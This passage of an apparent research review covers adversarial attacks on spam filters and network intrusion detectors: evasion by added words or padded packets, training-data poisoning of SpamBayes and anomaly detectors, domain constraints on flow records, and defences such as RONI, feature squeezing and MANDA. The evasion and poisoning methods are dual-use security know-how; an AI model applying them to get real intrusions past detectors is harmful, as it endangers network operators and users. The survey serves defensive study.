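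These results assume that each side knows all of the other's costs, and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek called such assumptions unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words the spammer used heavily became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they stopped indicating spam. Methods for handling concept drift, the gradual change of data over time, don't solve this, because here the data change in response to the classifier.

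Dalvi and colleagues named intrusion detection as another use for the method but tested it only on email. A network version would need a cost for every change an attacker might make to a flow. Adding a packet to a flow can change its packet count, total bytes, mean packet size and rate all at once, whereas adding a word to an email doesn't change the other words.

### Spreading the weight over many words

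Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, addressed spam filters' reliance on a few strong words. *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) describes one of Kolcz and Teo's methods, called averaging. The developer trains several linear classifiers on the same messages, each with a different random subset of the words, and averages their weights. Moderately useful words gain weight in the classifiers trained without the strongest words.

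Suppose a spam message scores 6 points above the threshold. If the three most innocent words have weights of −3, −2 and −1, adding them gets the message through. If every innocent word has a weight of −0.5, the spammer must add twelve. But the filter then makes less use of its best evidence, so it may become less accurate on unaltered mail.

Globerson and Roweis (2006) had developed a related method, which trains a classifier for the worst case in which an adversary deletes some of its inputs. They applied it to both spam and handwritten digits, so the idea isn't tied to text, but it assumes the attacker can alter only a limited number of inputs. In the gradient attack on the two-feature detector described earlier, every input moved by ε, and the score fell by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Weights of 7 and 0 give the same fall as weights of 3.5 and 3.5, so spreading the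 weight across features doesn't help against this attack. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* makes the general point that the best way to constrain a linear classifier's weights depends on the kind of evasion attack. For flow records, the number of altered statistics is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because the statistics change together.

### Poisoning the filter

Retraining also gives an attacker a way in. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, through its training mail. SpamBayes starts from a raw score for each word w:

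P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. If there are 5,000 of each kind, a word that occurs in 2 spam and 20 legitimate messages has a score of 0.09. Suppose an attacker then sends 101 messages that contain the word, and the user correctly labels them as spam. Its score rises to 0.83, and legitimate messages that use it are now more likely to be blocked.

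Nelson and colleagues filled their attack messages with 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. But the attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages together. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes earlier tests in which common words reduced a filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, from 84% to 67% in one case and from 94% to 84% in another.

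Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called reject on negative impact (RONI), which measures how much each new message harms a filter trained on it. RONI trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares the two versions' mistakes on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the message if the average harm is too great. Each dictionary-style attack message made the filter correctly classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam reduced that number by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack message in the test and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

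RONI failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker tries to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. RONI misses the attack because the harm falls on a message that has not yet arrived. Using 300 attack messages and guessing only 30% of the words in the target, the attacker changed the classification of 60% of the 20 targets. Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each round of training. Legitimate mail then stayed out of the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure".

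RONI would be harder to use on flow records, even against broad poisoning. An email containing 90,000 words changes 90,000 word scores at once, so its effect is easy to measure. A flow record adds one row of about 80 numbers, and an attacker can spread the poison over thousands of rows that each do little harm.

### One evaluation for spam, biometrics and network traffic

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) applies one testing procedure to three kinds of classifier. The tester specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and works out the best attack under those assumptions. The tester then builds training and test data that contain this attack and measures the classifier's performance, at increasing attack strengths where possible.

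Eight spam filters were trained on 10,000 messages from 2007 and tested on the next 10,000. They used two types of linear classifier, each with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knew every weight and could add or disguise a limited number of words. Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well. With 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter, every spam message got through. Logistic regression with a 20,000-word vocabulary was the hardest to evade, an advantage that an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown. These were simple word-based filters trained on old mail, so the 30-to-50-word range is not an estimate for today's mail services.

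The biometric system combined a fingerprint score with a face score, using data from 517 people. Biggio, Fumera and Roli simulated perfect fakes of one trait by giving the impostor the real user's score for it. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors, a fake face raised the share of accepted impostors to 10%, and a fake fingerprint raised it to about 70%. Many designers had believed that an impostor would have to fake both traits. Perfect fakes are a pessimistic assumption, but the result is a reason not to assume that two detectors are safer than one.

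The network detector counted how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred in the contents of each packet sent to a web server in 2006. It learned a boundary around normal traffic from 20,000 packets and was tested on another 20,000 normal packets and 205 malicious ones. The attacker poisoned the training data with packets that had the same byte counts as the planned intrusions. Such packets are easy to make, because shuffling an intrusion's bytes destroys its function but leaves the counts unchanged. Biggio, Fumera and Roli inserted the counts directly into the training data without building the packets.

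The parameter γ controls how closely the boundary follows individual training packets. Without poisoning, a tight boundary (γ = 0.5) did slightly better than a smooth one (γ = 0.01). With about 1% poison, the tight boundary already did worse, because it formed a small "normal" region around each poisoned packet. The smooth boundary barely changed until the poison exceeded 30%.

The testing procedure therefore worked for both spam and network traffic, but the best design choice differed between them. The network result covers only one attack on one kind of detector, so a detector that uses flow statistics rather than packet contents would need its own test.

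### Defending a detector that learns what is normal

Several of the researchers who poisoned SpamBayes also worked on network traffic. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied a detector based on principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most. The detector treats variation along those directions as normal and flags variation outside them. An attacker who sends irregular extra traffic during training can shift the directions towards a planned attack, so that the detector later accepts it.

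Rubinstein and colleagues tested such poisoning and developed a defence. Biggio, Fumera and Roli list it among methods that use robust statistics to withstand a limited amount of contaminated data. For example, if nine traffic readings are 100 and a poisoned one is 1,000, the mean is 190 but the median is still 100. Theirs is the clearest example of a defence built for network traffic from the start, and it works only if the attacker controls no more than a small part of the training data.

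Another common approach is to remove suspicious data before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang argue that stronger attacks get past such filters. A filter that removes outliers still accepts everything inside some boundary, and an attacker who knows the boundary can choose the most harmful points within it.

A simple anomaly detector shows how this could work on a network. It uses the average of n past observations as its centre and accepts any new one within a distance r. Each accepted observation is added to the average. If the attacker always places a point at the edge, the first one moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the next by r/(n + 2), and so on. Moving the centre by r takes about 1.7n points, or 17,000 if n is 10,000, and moving it by 3r takes about 190,000. But if the detector gives every new observation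 a fixed weight of 1/n, to keep up with changing traffic, the attacker needs only 10,000 points for each distance r, or 30,000 for 3r. Fast updating, which helped against good-word attacks, therefore reduces the number of points this attack needs.

The attacker's share of the traffic matters more. If the attacker supplies 5% of the observations and the rest average out at the original centre, the legitimate traffic keeps pulling the fixed-weight detector's centre back, and the centre stops moving after shifting by about 5% of r. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds of this kind for attackers with full or limited control of the training data.

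### What mail services have that networks often lack

Email users can supply labels for training a spam filter. Some of the labels that Lowd and Meek got from Hotmail users were wrong, by accident or on purpose, but they came from outside the filter. An anomaly-based network detector often has no outside source of labels. Its operators collect traffic during normal use and assume it is harmless, perhaps after removing whatever a signature-based detector flags. An intrusion that gets past both detectors can then become a training example of normal traffic.

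The labels also make fast retraining possible. When spam gets through, the recipient can report it, and the mail service can use the report in its next update. An intruder who gets into a network tries to stay unnoticed, so weeks may pass before anyone can label the traffic correctly.

People can also judge a message by reading it. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) described intuitively doing something like RONI when training a filter by hand. A row of packet counts and durations is harder to judge, because an analyst usually has to find out which machines were involved and what they were supposed to be doing.

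Finally, a mail service can judge a message by its sender as well as its content. Faking a history of sending legitimate mail is harder than adding a few innocent words to a message, and filters such as SpamAssassin use learned word scores as only one part of their decision. Network operators can also block addresses with a bad history, but this doesn't help when the attacker has taken over a computer inside the organisation, because that computer has a good history.

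## How does network data differ from images and text?

An image defence can treat its input as a list of brightness values, all of the same kind, and assume an attacker can change each one separately. Neither assumption holds for flow records. In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues give examples of records that an image attack could produce but a network could not: a UDP flow with TCP flags, a negative round-trip time, and a single flow that connects to several services at once.

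### Columns of different kinds and sizes

Packet counts are whole numbers, durations can take any positive value, and the protocol is a category. Models need numerical input, so developers usually give each category its own column (one-hot encoding). A TCP flow then has 1 in the TCP column and 0 in the columns for UDP and for ICMP, which carries error and test messages. One-hot encoding turns the 41 features of NSL-KDD, a widely used dataset derived from one from 1999, into 123 columns.

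A gradient attack with a small budget can turn a TCP row into one that is 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP, which matches no packet. If the tester rounds the values, the row goes back to TCP, so an attacker with a budget below 0.5 can't change the protocol.

The columns also have different units. Developers often rescale each one to run from 0 to 1, and a single budget ε then means something different in each column:

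| Column | Range before scaling | What ε = 0.1 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0 to 120 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Port number | 0 to 65,535 | about 6,554 port numbers |
| Protocol is UDP | 0 or 1 | a tenth of a protocol |

Adding 12 seconds makes a 2-second flow seven times as long but lengthens a 100-second flow by only 12%. If the training data included one flow of 1,200 seconds, the same ε would allow a change of 120 seconds instead of 12. The distance between port numbers has no meaning. Ports 22 and 23 are adjacent, but 22 normally carries SSH, an encrypted remote login, and 23 carries Telnet, an unencrypted one. Web servers use both 80 and 443, which are far apart.

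Some researchers take logarithms first, so that a step multiplies a value instead of adding to it. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, did this with records from CICIDS2017 and converted the budget back to raw units. The typical feature could change by a factor of 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.5. But at ε = 0.5 the factor ranged from 2.4 to 13 across the middle half of the features, so the same budget was still strict for some features and loose for others.

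One budget ε for adversarial training, or one noise level σ for randomised smoothing, is therefore hard to justify. Feature squeezing has a similar problem. Rounding port numbers to 4 bits leaves 16 levels spaced 4,369 apart, so ports 22, 80 and 443 all become 0. The filter removes the difference between a remote login (port 22) and a visit to a website (port 80 or 443) rather than surplus detail.

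A flow record also has far fewer numbers than a photograph. This should make it harder to attack, because tiny changes have less chance to add up. But in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, the earlier version of the journal article above, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) found that changing three features was sometimes enough to make a model misclassify over 80% of the test records. They attribute this partly to features whose values are heavily skewed towards one class. Each of these features has a lot of influence, more than a single pixel usually has.

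### The valid set

Let X be the set of all rows that the model could read, and let c₁ to cₘ be the domain constraints, each of which is either true or false for a given row. The valid set is

V = {x ∈ X : c₁(x), c₂(x), …, cₘ(x) are all true}

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) divides the possible inputs in this way and restates the attacker's problem. The attacker looks for the smallest change α that makes the model get x + α wrong and keeps x + α within both the budget and V.

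For a photograph, the set of valid inputs, V, contains every list of pixel values within the allowed range. For flow records, V is also limited by relationships between the features. Some of these constraints are equations, such as total bytes = packets × mean size. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so nearly every small independent change to all three breaks the equation. Other constraints set an order, such as minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum packet size.

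In a third kind of constraint, the value of one categorical feature limits the values that other features can take. Sheatsley and colleagues (2020) call the protocol a primary feature for this reason. In NSL-KDD, they found 112 columns compatible with TCP but only 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP, so an attacker who uses TCP can alter far more of them.

The table shows three ways of changing a 2-second flow of 10 packets and 6,000 bytes, assuming that the attacker fits any extra packets into the same 2 seconds.

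| Change | Packets | Total bytes | Mean size | Bytes per second | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6,000 | 600 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Raise only the mean | 10 | 6,000 | 660 | 3,000 | No: 10 × 660 = 6,600 |
| Add five 1,000-byte packets | 15 | 11,000 | 733 | 5,500 | Yes |
| Add two 960-byte packets | 12 | 7,920 | 660 | 3,960 | Yes |

In the last row, the attacker can reach a mean of 660, but only by also changing the packet count, the total and the byte rate. The largest packet size and the spread of sizes may change too. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) calls these unwanted changes side-effect features, a term from Pierazzi and colleagues, and argues that they explain why success rates in feature space overstate what attackers can achieve with real objects. If the detector treats a high byte rate as suspicious, the side effect may cancel out the benefit of the larger mean.

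An image defence that lets each value vary independently therefore prepares the model for many rows like the second one. Being in V doesn't guarantee that a row is realisable. Zaro enforced eight equations of this kind and pointed out that a row can satisfy all of them even if no packet sequence could produce it.

### Which changes are possible, and which are small?

An attacker can usually add packets, pad them or wait longer between them, but can't leave out a packet that the attack needs. In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) excluded methods that delete or reorder packets from their comparison because these changes break the attack. In the example above, adding packets can only increase the packet count and the total bytes. The mean packet size can rise or fall. For example, ten extra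 packets of 100 bytes would lower it to 350.

The attacker also has little control over what the server sends back. Zaro allowed changes to only 42 of 82 features, and excluded the server's replies, TCP flags and protocol fields. Even some of the 42, such as bytes per second, depend partly on the server's replies.

Unlike the usual image budget, a realistic budget for a flow would allow no change in about half the columns, and only increases in some of the others. It might also need to allow very large changes in the columns the attacker controls, because a patient attacker can make a port scan, which checks a computer for open services, last ten times as long.

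Nobody judges flow records by eye, so researchers have proposed several replacements for the image budget:

- Sheatsley and colleagues count how many features the attacker changes, although one extra packet can alter many at once.
- Their 2021 study also keeps each feature within the range already seen for that kind of attack. For example, an altered flood of traffic must keep a packet rate that some recorded flood had.
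- Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith gave features different weights and limits in a version of Carlini and Wagner's image attack, according to Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*.
- Han and colleagues limit the extra packets and the delay, which comes closest to measuring what the change costs the attacker.

The choice of allowed changes affects the defence as well as the test, because adversarial training and randomised smoothing both assume that these changes leave the correct label the same. The correct label for traffic depends on what the traffic does. A flood slowed to a hundredth of its speed may no longer harm the server, while a port scan slowed by the same factor still finds the open ports.

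### From the record back to the packets

An attacker who has found a promising row of features still needs packets that produce it. Han and colleagues describe the step from traffic to features as "neither invertible nor differentiable". A flow with 10 packets and 6,000 bytes could have 600 bytes in every packet, or 200 in five packets and 1,000 in the other five. The standard deviation of packet size would distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't give the order of the packets.

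Saving an altered input as traffic can also undo the attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), examples made with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, lost some or all of their adversarial effect when they were saved as packet captures and their features were extracted again. One of the paper's two defences therefore worked on examples held in memory, which never had to exist as packets. A defence can score well in such a test by stopping attacks that would have failed as real traffic.

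But the failure of image defences with obfuscated gradients suggests that the missing gradient is weak protection by itself. A feature extractor makes the packet sequences that the detector misclassifies harder to find, but does not remove them.

### Do constraints protect the detector?

Constraints only remove options from an attacker, so they can't make an attack easier. Whether they limit the attacker enough to stop the attack depends on which options remain. The two-feature detector from the first section gave a malicious flow a score of 0.70 and flagged anything above 0. With ε = 0.15, an attacker who could change both the packet rate and the packet size lowered the score to −0.35. If the attack needs its full packet rate, the attacker can only increase the packet size, which lowers the score to 0.25, and the detector still flags the flow. At ε = 0.25, however, the attacker can evade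 the detector by changing packet size alone, because padding the average packet from 600 to 975 bytes lowers the score to −0.05.

Sheatsley and colleagues (2020) tested how much room protocol rules leave an attacker in practice. They compared models trained on two network datasets, NSL-KDD and the newer UNSW-NB15, with models trained on images of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. Their attack changed one influential feature at a time. Whenever a change broke a protocol rule, the attack adjusted other features to satisfy the rule again. The network models misclassified more than 95% of the altered records, about the same rate as the image models. Against one NSL-KDD model, the method succeeded on 99% to 100% of the records in each of four attack classes, changing about four columns on average.

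The study then restricted the attacker to randomly chosen features. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features. With five, it was slightly below 50% on 317 records that the model had classified most confidently, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to an attacker this restricted.

These success rates are for rows that passed loose validity rules, which covered protocols, services and flags but not arithmetic such as total bytes. The attack also often changed the service to IRC, an internet chat protocol, because NSL-KDD records with that value are mostly benign. The altered row still obeys the rules of TCP, but an attack on a web server no longer reaches the server if its service is changed to chat. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledged that it is difficult to check whether altered records still describe working attacks, which is partly why they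 ran the test with random features. The models were also only about 75% to 77% accurate before any attack.

The 2021 study reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its method for learning the constraints from data starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that a real record breaks. If the data contain SSH only over TCP, the time service NTP only over UDP, and the address-lookup service DNS over both, the remaining rules allow exactly those combinations. For NSL-KDD, reduced to 11 features, 5,330 rules remained.

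Sheatsley and colleagues then ran PGD, the repeated gradient attack, with steps of 0.01. After more than ten steps, at least 60% of its examples broke a rule, rising to 82% in the worst case. A program tried to repair these examples by changing up to a fifth of their features. Enforcing the rules restored accuracy by up to 34%, but on a dataset of phishing websites, not network traffic. The study also counted every example the program couldn't repair as correctly classified, and these made up about 40% of the PGD examples on the phishing data. Part of the gain may therefore reflect the limits of the repair program.

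The two studies are compatible because they used different attacks. PGD changes every column and so breaks many rules at once, while the 2020 attack changed few columns and followed the protocol rules from the start. Results for the 2021 study's own attack, which also changes one feature at a time, support this explanation. That attack broke rules in at most 10% of cases after ten steps, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the program could repair almost all of its examples. Constraints therefore protect much more against an attack borrowed from image research than against one designed for network records.

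### How many adversarial examples are valid?

Grini and colleagues ran seven standard attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD and checked whether the resulting examples were valid. Depending on the attack, up to 80.3% were invalid. After they discarded these, the attacks' measured severity, meaning how much they damaged the classifier, fell in most cases by between 52% and nearly 100%.

Their results for examples transferred to other models show which attacks survived. The table includes PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach (JSMA), which changes a few influential features. Sheatsley and colleagues based the attack in their 2020 study on JSMA.

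| Target model | Attack | Severity, all examples | Severity, valid examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | PGD | 54.38 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | PGD | 48.03 | 4.27 |
| Random forest | Carlini and Wagner | 39.20 | 31.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | JSMA | 35.39 | 44.13 |

PGD became almost harmless, but the more selective attacks sometimes kept most of their effect. JSMA's valid examples did more damage than its full set of examples against the nearest-neighbours model, which labels a record by comparing it with the most similar training records.

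Grini and colleagues conclude that ignoring constraints makes detectors look much more vulnerable than they are, and their figures support this for the image attacks they ran. They also found that several attacks on a convolutional network produced no valid examples, and suggest that complex models are more robust under constraints. That doesn't follow, because the attacks weren't designed to keep examples valid, and an attacker who can repair an invalid example has no reason to discard it. The published filter is also narrower than the paper's discussion of "numerical dependencies" implies. It checks protocols, services, flags and yes-or-no columns, but not whether byte counts and packet counts agree.

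In Zaro's tests, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows, on average, broke an equation involving a feature the attack had changed. Zaro then repeated the attacks, repairing the flows by recalculating the dependent features after every step. In one test, the attacker queried the detector repeatedly with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.5. A small convolutional network detected 18.7% of the original altered flows and 20.7% of the repaired ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. At budgets up to 0.2, the lowest detection rate with repair rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for this network but fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for a transformer, another type of neural network.

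A high share of invalid examples therefore doesn't show that a detector is safe, since nearby valid versions may work just as well. Zaro's result comes from a single-author preprint and covers eight equations but no packets. Tests that alter traffic directly do cover packets.

### Altering the packets themselves

Han and colleagues altered recorded attack traffic and then extracted its features as usual. Their main target was Kitsune, a detector built from many small autoencoders that summarises recent packets instead of whole flows. The simulated attackers could change only traffic from their own machines, could add only limited packets and delay, and never saw the detector's output. Only some of them knew which features Kitsune used. The table shows the share of originally detected malicious traffic that escaped detection after the changes.

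| Traffic | Attacker knows the features | Attacker knows none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning for devices | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending unexpected inputs to find faults) | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| Flood using a device-discovery protocol | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| Flood from many machines | 55.9% | 33.1% |

Floods from many machines were the hardest to disguise because they differed so much from normal traffic that the permitted changes often weren't enough. Han and colleagues also tested six models on flow statistics from CICFlowMeter. Depending on the model, 31% to 85% of the botnet traffic and 26% to 50% of the flood traffic escaped detection. With Kitsune's own model, using flow statistics instead of packet-based features reduced the escape rate for botnet traffic from 99.4% to 38.9%, so the choice of features can matter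 as much as the choice of model.

Han and colleagues replayed the altered traffic on test networks to check that it still worked. Every attack had the same outcome as before, though some took longer and the floods used less bandwidth. This is much stronger evidence that the attacks still work than a valid row of data would be. But the attacks came from recordings, and the detectors didn't read the packets' contents, so the results don't show how often live intrusions would evade a commercial product.

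Han and colleagues also used the attack to find which features it exploited most. Using this to remove a fifth of the features cut the escape rate by more than half in most cases and had little effect on ordinary detection. They tested this defence against their own attack, but an attacker who knew which features remained might do better.

Changing traffic at the packet level can still produce unrealistic attacks. *PLAA* (2026) tests packet-level attacks on six detectors and reports that a gap remains between its adversarial traffic and real traffic. In one case, the changes increased the sending rate of an attack that is slow by nature. The packets could exist on a network, but they no longer fitted the attack they were supposed to carry out.

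### Errors and shortcuts in the data

Three of Han and colleagues' six traffic sets came from CICIDS2017, the collection that Zaro also used. Its flaws affect tests of both attacks and defences. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) describes a timing fault, reported by Engelen and colleagues in 2021, that made the program CICFlowMeter end TCP connections in the wrong place. The program also duplicated some features, miscalculated others and sometimes identified the wrong protocol. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) adds that the people who staged the traffic incorrectly implemented one of the attacks, a flood called DoS Hulk. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps and labelling errors.

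A wrong label can make a detector's correct answer look like a successful evasion, or the reverse. Miscalculated features may make a valid record break an equation it should obey, so constraints learned from the data describe the feature-extraction software's mistakes as well as the network. Different programs can also extract different values from the same packets, so a record designed to fool a detector that uses one program may not fool one that uses another.

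Researchers have since released corrected versions. Zaro started with 2.1 million flows from one of them and still removed 384,774, all but 28 of which were exact copies of other flows with the same label. If such copies stay in, a random split can put the same record in both the training and the test data, and the model can classify it correctly by memorising it. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers who use CICIDS2017 often select different classes from it or interpret them differently, so two papers can name the same dataset but test different things.

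Even when the records are correct, a model can learn shortcut features, which predict the label in one dataset for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. In NSL-KDD, for example, IRC predicts that traffic is harmless, but nothing about chat traffic makes it harmless on other networks. Zaro removed addresses, port numbers and timestamps before training because a model could use them to recognise the staged attacks.

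Shortcuts can distort a robustness test in either direction. A detector looks more fragile than it might be with better data if the attacker can change the shortcut, as with IRC. If the attacker can't change it, the detector may look robust for a reason that disappears on another network. In Zaro's tests, the attacks hardly affected models built from decision trees, and Zaro suggests that these models may rely on server replies and flags, which the simulated attacker wasn't allowed to alter. Zaro didn't test this explanation, but if it is correct, the result would depend on whether those features are equally informative on a real network.

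Laboratory traffic is a poor guide to how detectors perform in the field. The simulated users in CICIDS2017 lack much of the harmless but unusual behaviour found in a large organisation. All four of Zaro's detectors caught at least 99.9% of known attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but Zaro describes these figures as an upper limit on field performance, not an estimate of it.

### Traffic that changes over time

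Zaro looked for concept drift on a small scale within CICIDS2017 by training on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and testing on the latest 30%. The convolutional network's detection of known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, and its lowest detection rate under adversarial attack, at budgets up to 0.2, fell from 90.9% to 80.3%. False alarms rose from 1.0% to 1.6%, which would mean many more of them on a network where nearly all traffic is harmless. These changes appeared within a single week of staged traffic, so the test does not measure drift over months on a working network.

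New kinds of attack are harder to detect than altered versions of known ones. Zaro retrained each detector without one family of attacks, such as port scans, and tested it on that family. On average across six families, the random forest detected 76.2% of the unseen attacks, boosted trees 40.2%, the convolutional network 25.8% and the transformer 22.8%. All four had detected at least 90.9% of altered versions of known attacks. Success against slightly altered attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will recognise new ones.

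The set of valid records can also drift over time. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned their rules from the NSL-KDD training data alone, 1.7% of the unaltered test records broke at least one. They suggest that operators could treat a rising share of violations as a sign of drift. But a defence that rejected every such record would also reject legitimate traffic that the training data had not covered. The arithmetic rules avoid this problem, since total bytes will always equal packets times mean size if the software calculates them correctly, but rules about services can become outdated. Websites used TCP when the data behind NSL-KDD were recorded, whereas HTTP/3, the latest version of the web's main protocol, runs over UDP.

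## Do input cleaning and attack detection carry over?

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and either clean its input or use a separate check to reject suspicious inputs. Feature squeezing and MagNet work this way on images, but attackers who knew about them could often evade them. A network version has the same weakness. Its developer also has to decide what cleaning a flow record means and keep false alarms few enough for operators to handle.

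### Squeezing a flow record

McCarthy and colleagues point out that blurring, cropping and resizing suit images, which often undergo such changes in cameras and scanners. They ask what it would mean to "rotate or blur a network packet". They also cite Martins and colleagues, who consider feature squeezing unsuitable outside images because compressing tabular data loses information.

These objections apply to the image versions of the methods, but they don't rule out a version for traffic. Squeezing discards information in images too, and some columns of a flow record may contain more detail than a detector needs. A developer could leave protocols and port numbers alone and round durations to the nearest power of two. An attacker who stretched a 2-second flow to 2.4 seconds would gain nothing, because both values round to 2. But a flow stretched to 20 seconds would round to 16, so rounding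 works best against the small changes that gradient attacks make in tests.

Removing whole features is a cruder form of feature squeezing. McCarthy and colleagues note that each feature a model uses is another that an attacker may be able to alter, and that attackers tend to need smaller changes when there are more features. Han and colleagues' defence, which removes the most exploited features, is consistent with this.

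Rosenberg and colleagues adapted feature squeezing to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Like the image version, their method, sequence squeezing, compares the classifier's confidence scores before and after squeezing. However, the developer needs a new squeezer for each kind of data. For a sequence of packets, it might replace each packet size with the nearest of a few common sizes. McCarthy and colleagues describe the method without giving a detection rate or mentioning an attacker who adapted to it. Such an attacker could search for a sequence that fools the classifier while keeping the two scores close, as the adaptive attack on feature squeezing did with images.

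### Cleaning with autoencoders and diffusion models

MagNet passes each picture through an autoencoder and gives the classifier the reconstruction. The autoencoder learns from unaltered pictures of every class, so a cleaned picture of a cat should still look like a cat. In network intrusion detection, "normal" data often means harmless traffic. An autoencoder trained only on harmless traffic may make a malicious record look more harmless, which could remove the evidence the detector needs. Training it on malicious records as well reduces the problem for known attacks, but the autoencoder may still distort new kinds of attack.

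The autoencoder's copy of a record may also break domain constraints. Suppose a TCP flow has 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 600 bytes. The autoencoder might return 9.7 packets, 6,100 bytes, a mean of 590 and a protocol that is 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP. Rounding fixes the protocol and the packet count, but 10 packets with a mean of 590 bytes total 5,900 bytes, not 6,100. This matters less than it would for an attacker, because the cleaned row never has to be sent as traffic. But the classifier now receives rows unlike those it was trained on, unless the developer recalculates the dependent columns or retrains the classifier on cleaned records.

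Diffusion models can also be used to clean inputs. The defender adds random noise to the record to mask the attacker's change, and a trained network then removes the noise in steps. Merzouk and colleagues proposed this for network intrusion detection in 2024. In *AMDS*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) count it among the promising approaches but warn that adaptive attackers may evade a defence that relies on a single signal. The noise must be large enough to mask the attacker's change but small enough to preserve the difference between malicious and harmless traffic. If the attacker can make large changes in some columns, there may be no noise level that meets both conditions.

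A defender can avoid these difficulties by using the autoencoder only to raise an alarm when a record and its copy differ too much. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* combines a score for this difference with a check on whether the result stays consistent under small changes. It calls the combination a practical defence against PANDA-style attacks, named after an earlier attack on network detectors. That conclusion is limited to this family of attacks and does not extend to attackers who design examples to pass both checks.

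### MANDA

*MANDA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed test of a detector built for network traffic. MANDA looks for two signs that somebody has altered a record to fool the intrusion detector.

One sign is disagreement with the record's neighbours. MANDA builds a model of the data manifold, meaning the clusters that malicious and harmless records form, from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled records. Records that are close together, or belong to the same cluster, tend to get the same label. A malicious record that an attacker has changed only slightly should still lie near other malicious records, even if the intrusion detector now labels it harmless. MANDA measures the disagreement as

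score₁ = ‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖

where p and q are the lists of class probabilities from the manifold model and the intrusion detector, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length of a list. Suppose the manifold model gives "harmless" 0.1 and "malicious" 0.9, and the intrusion detector gives 0.9 and 0.1. Each list has length 0.906, their sum (1, 1) has length 1.414, and the score is about 0.40. If the two lists are identical, the score is 0.

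The other sign is closeness to the intrusion detector's decision boundary, since an attacker who makes the smallest possible change stops just after crossing it. MANDA adds random noise to the record N times and compares the resulting probability lists pᵢ:

score₂ = (1/N) Σ ‖pᵢ‖ − (1/N) ‖Σ pᵢ‖

If half of the noisy copies give (0.9, 0.1) and the other half give (0.1, 0.9), the lists have an average length of 0.906, while their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a length of 0.707. The score is the difference, about 0.20. If every copy gives the same answer, the score is again 0. A logistic regression model then combines both scores into one decision.

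Wang and colleagues first tested MANDA on NSL-KDD, using a small neural network that separated denial-of-service attacks from normal traffic. The simulated attacker knew this network completely but couldn't change protocols or services, and could change each permitted feature by at most 5% of its range. The attacks lowered the network's accuracy from 91% to between 43% and 64%. Wang and colleagues call these attacks problem-space examples because of the restrictions, but they acknowledged in the 2021 version of the paper that they had not yet produced packet sequences.

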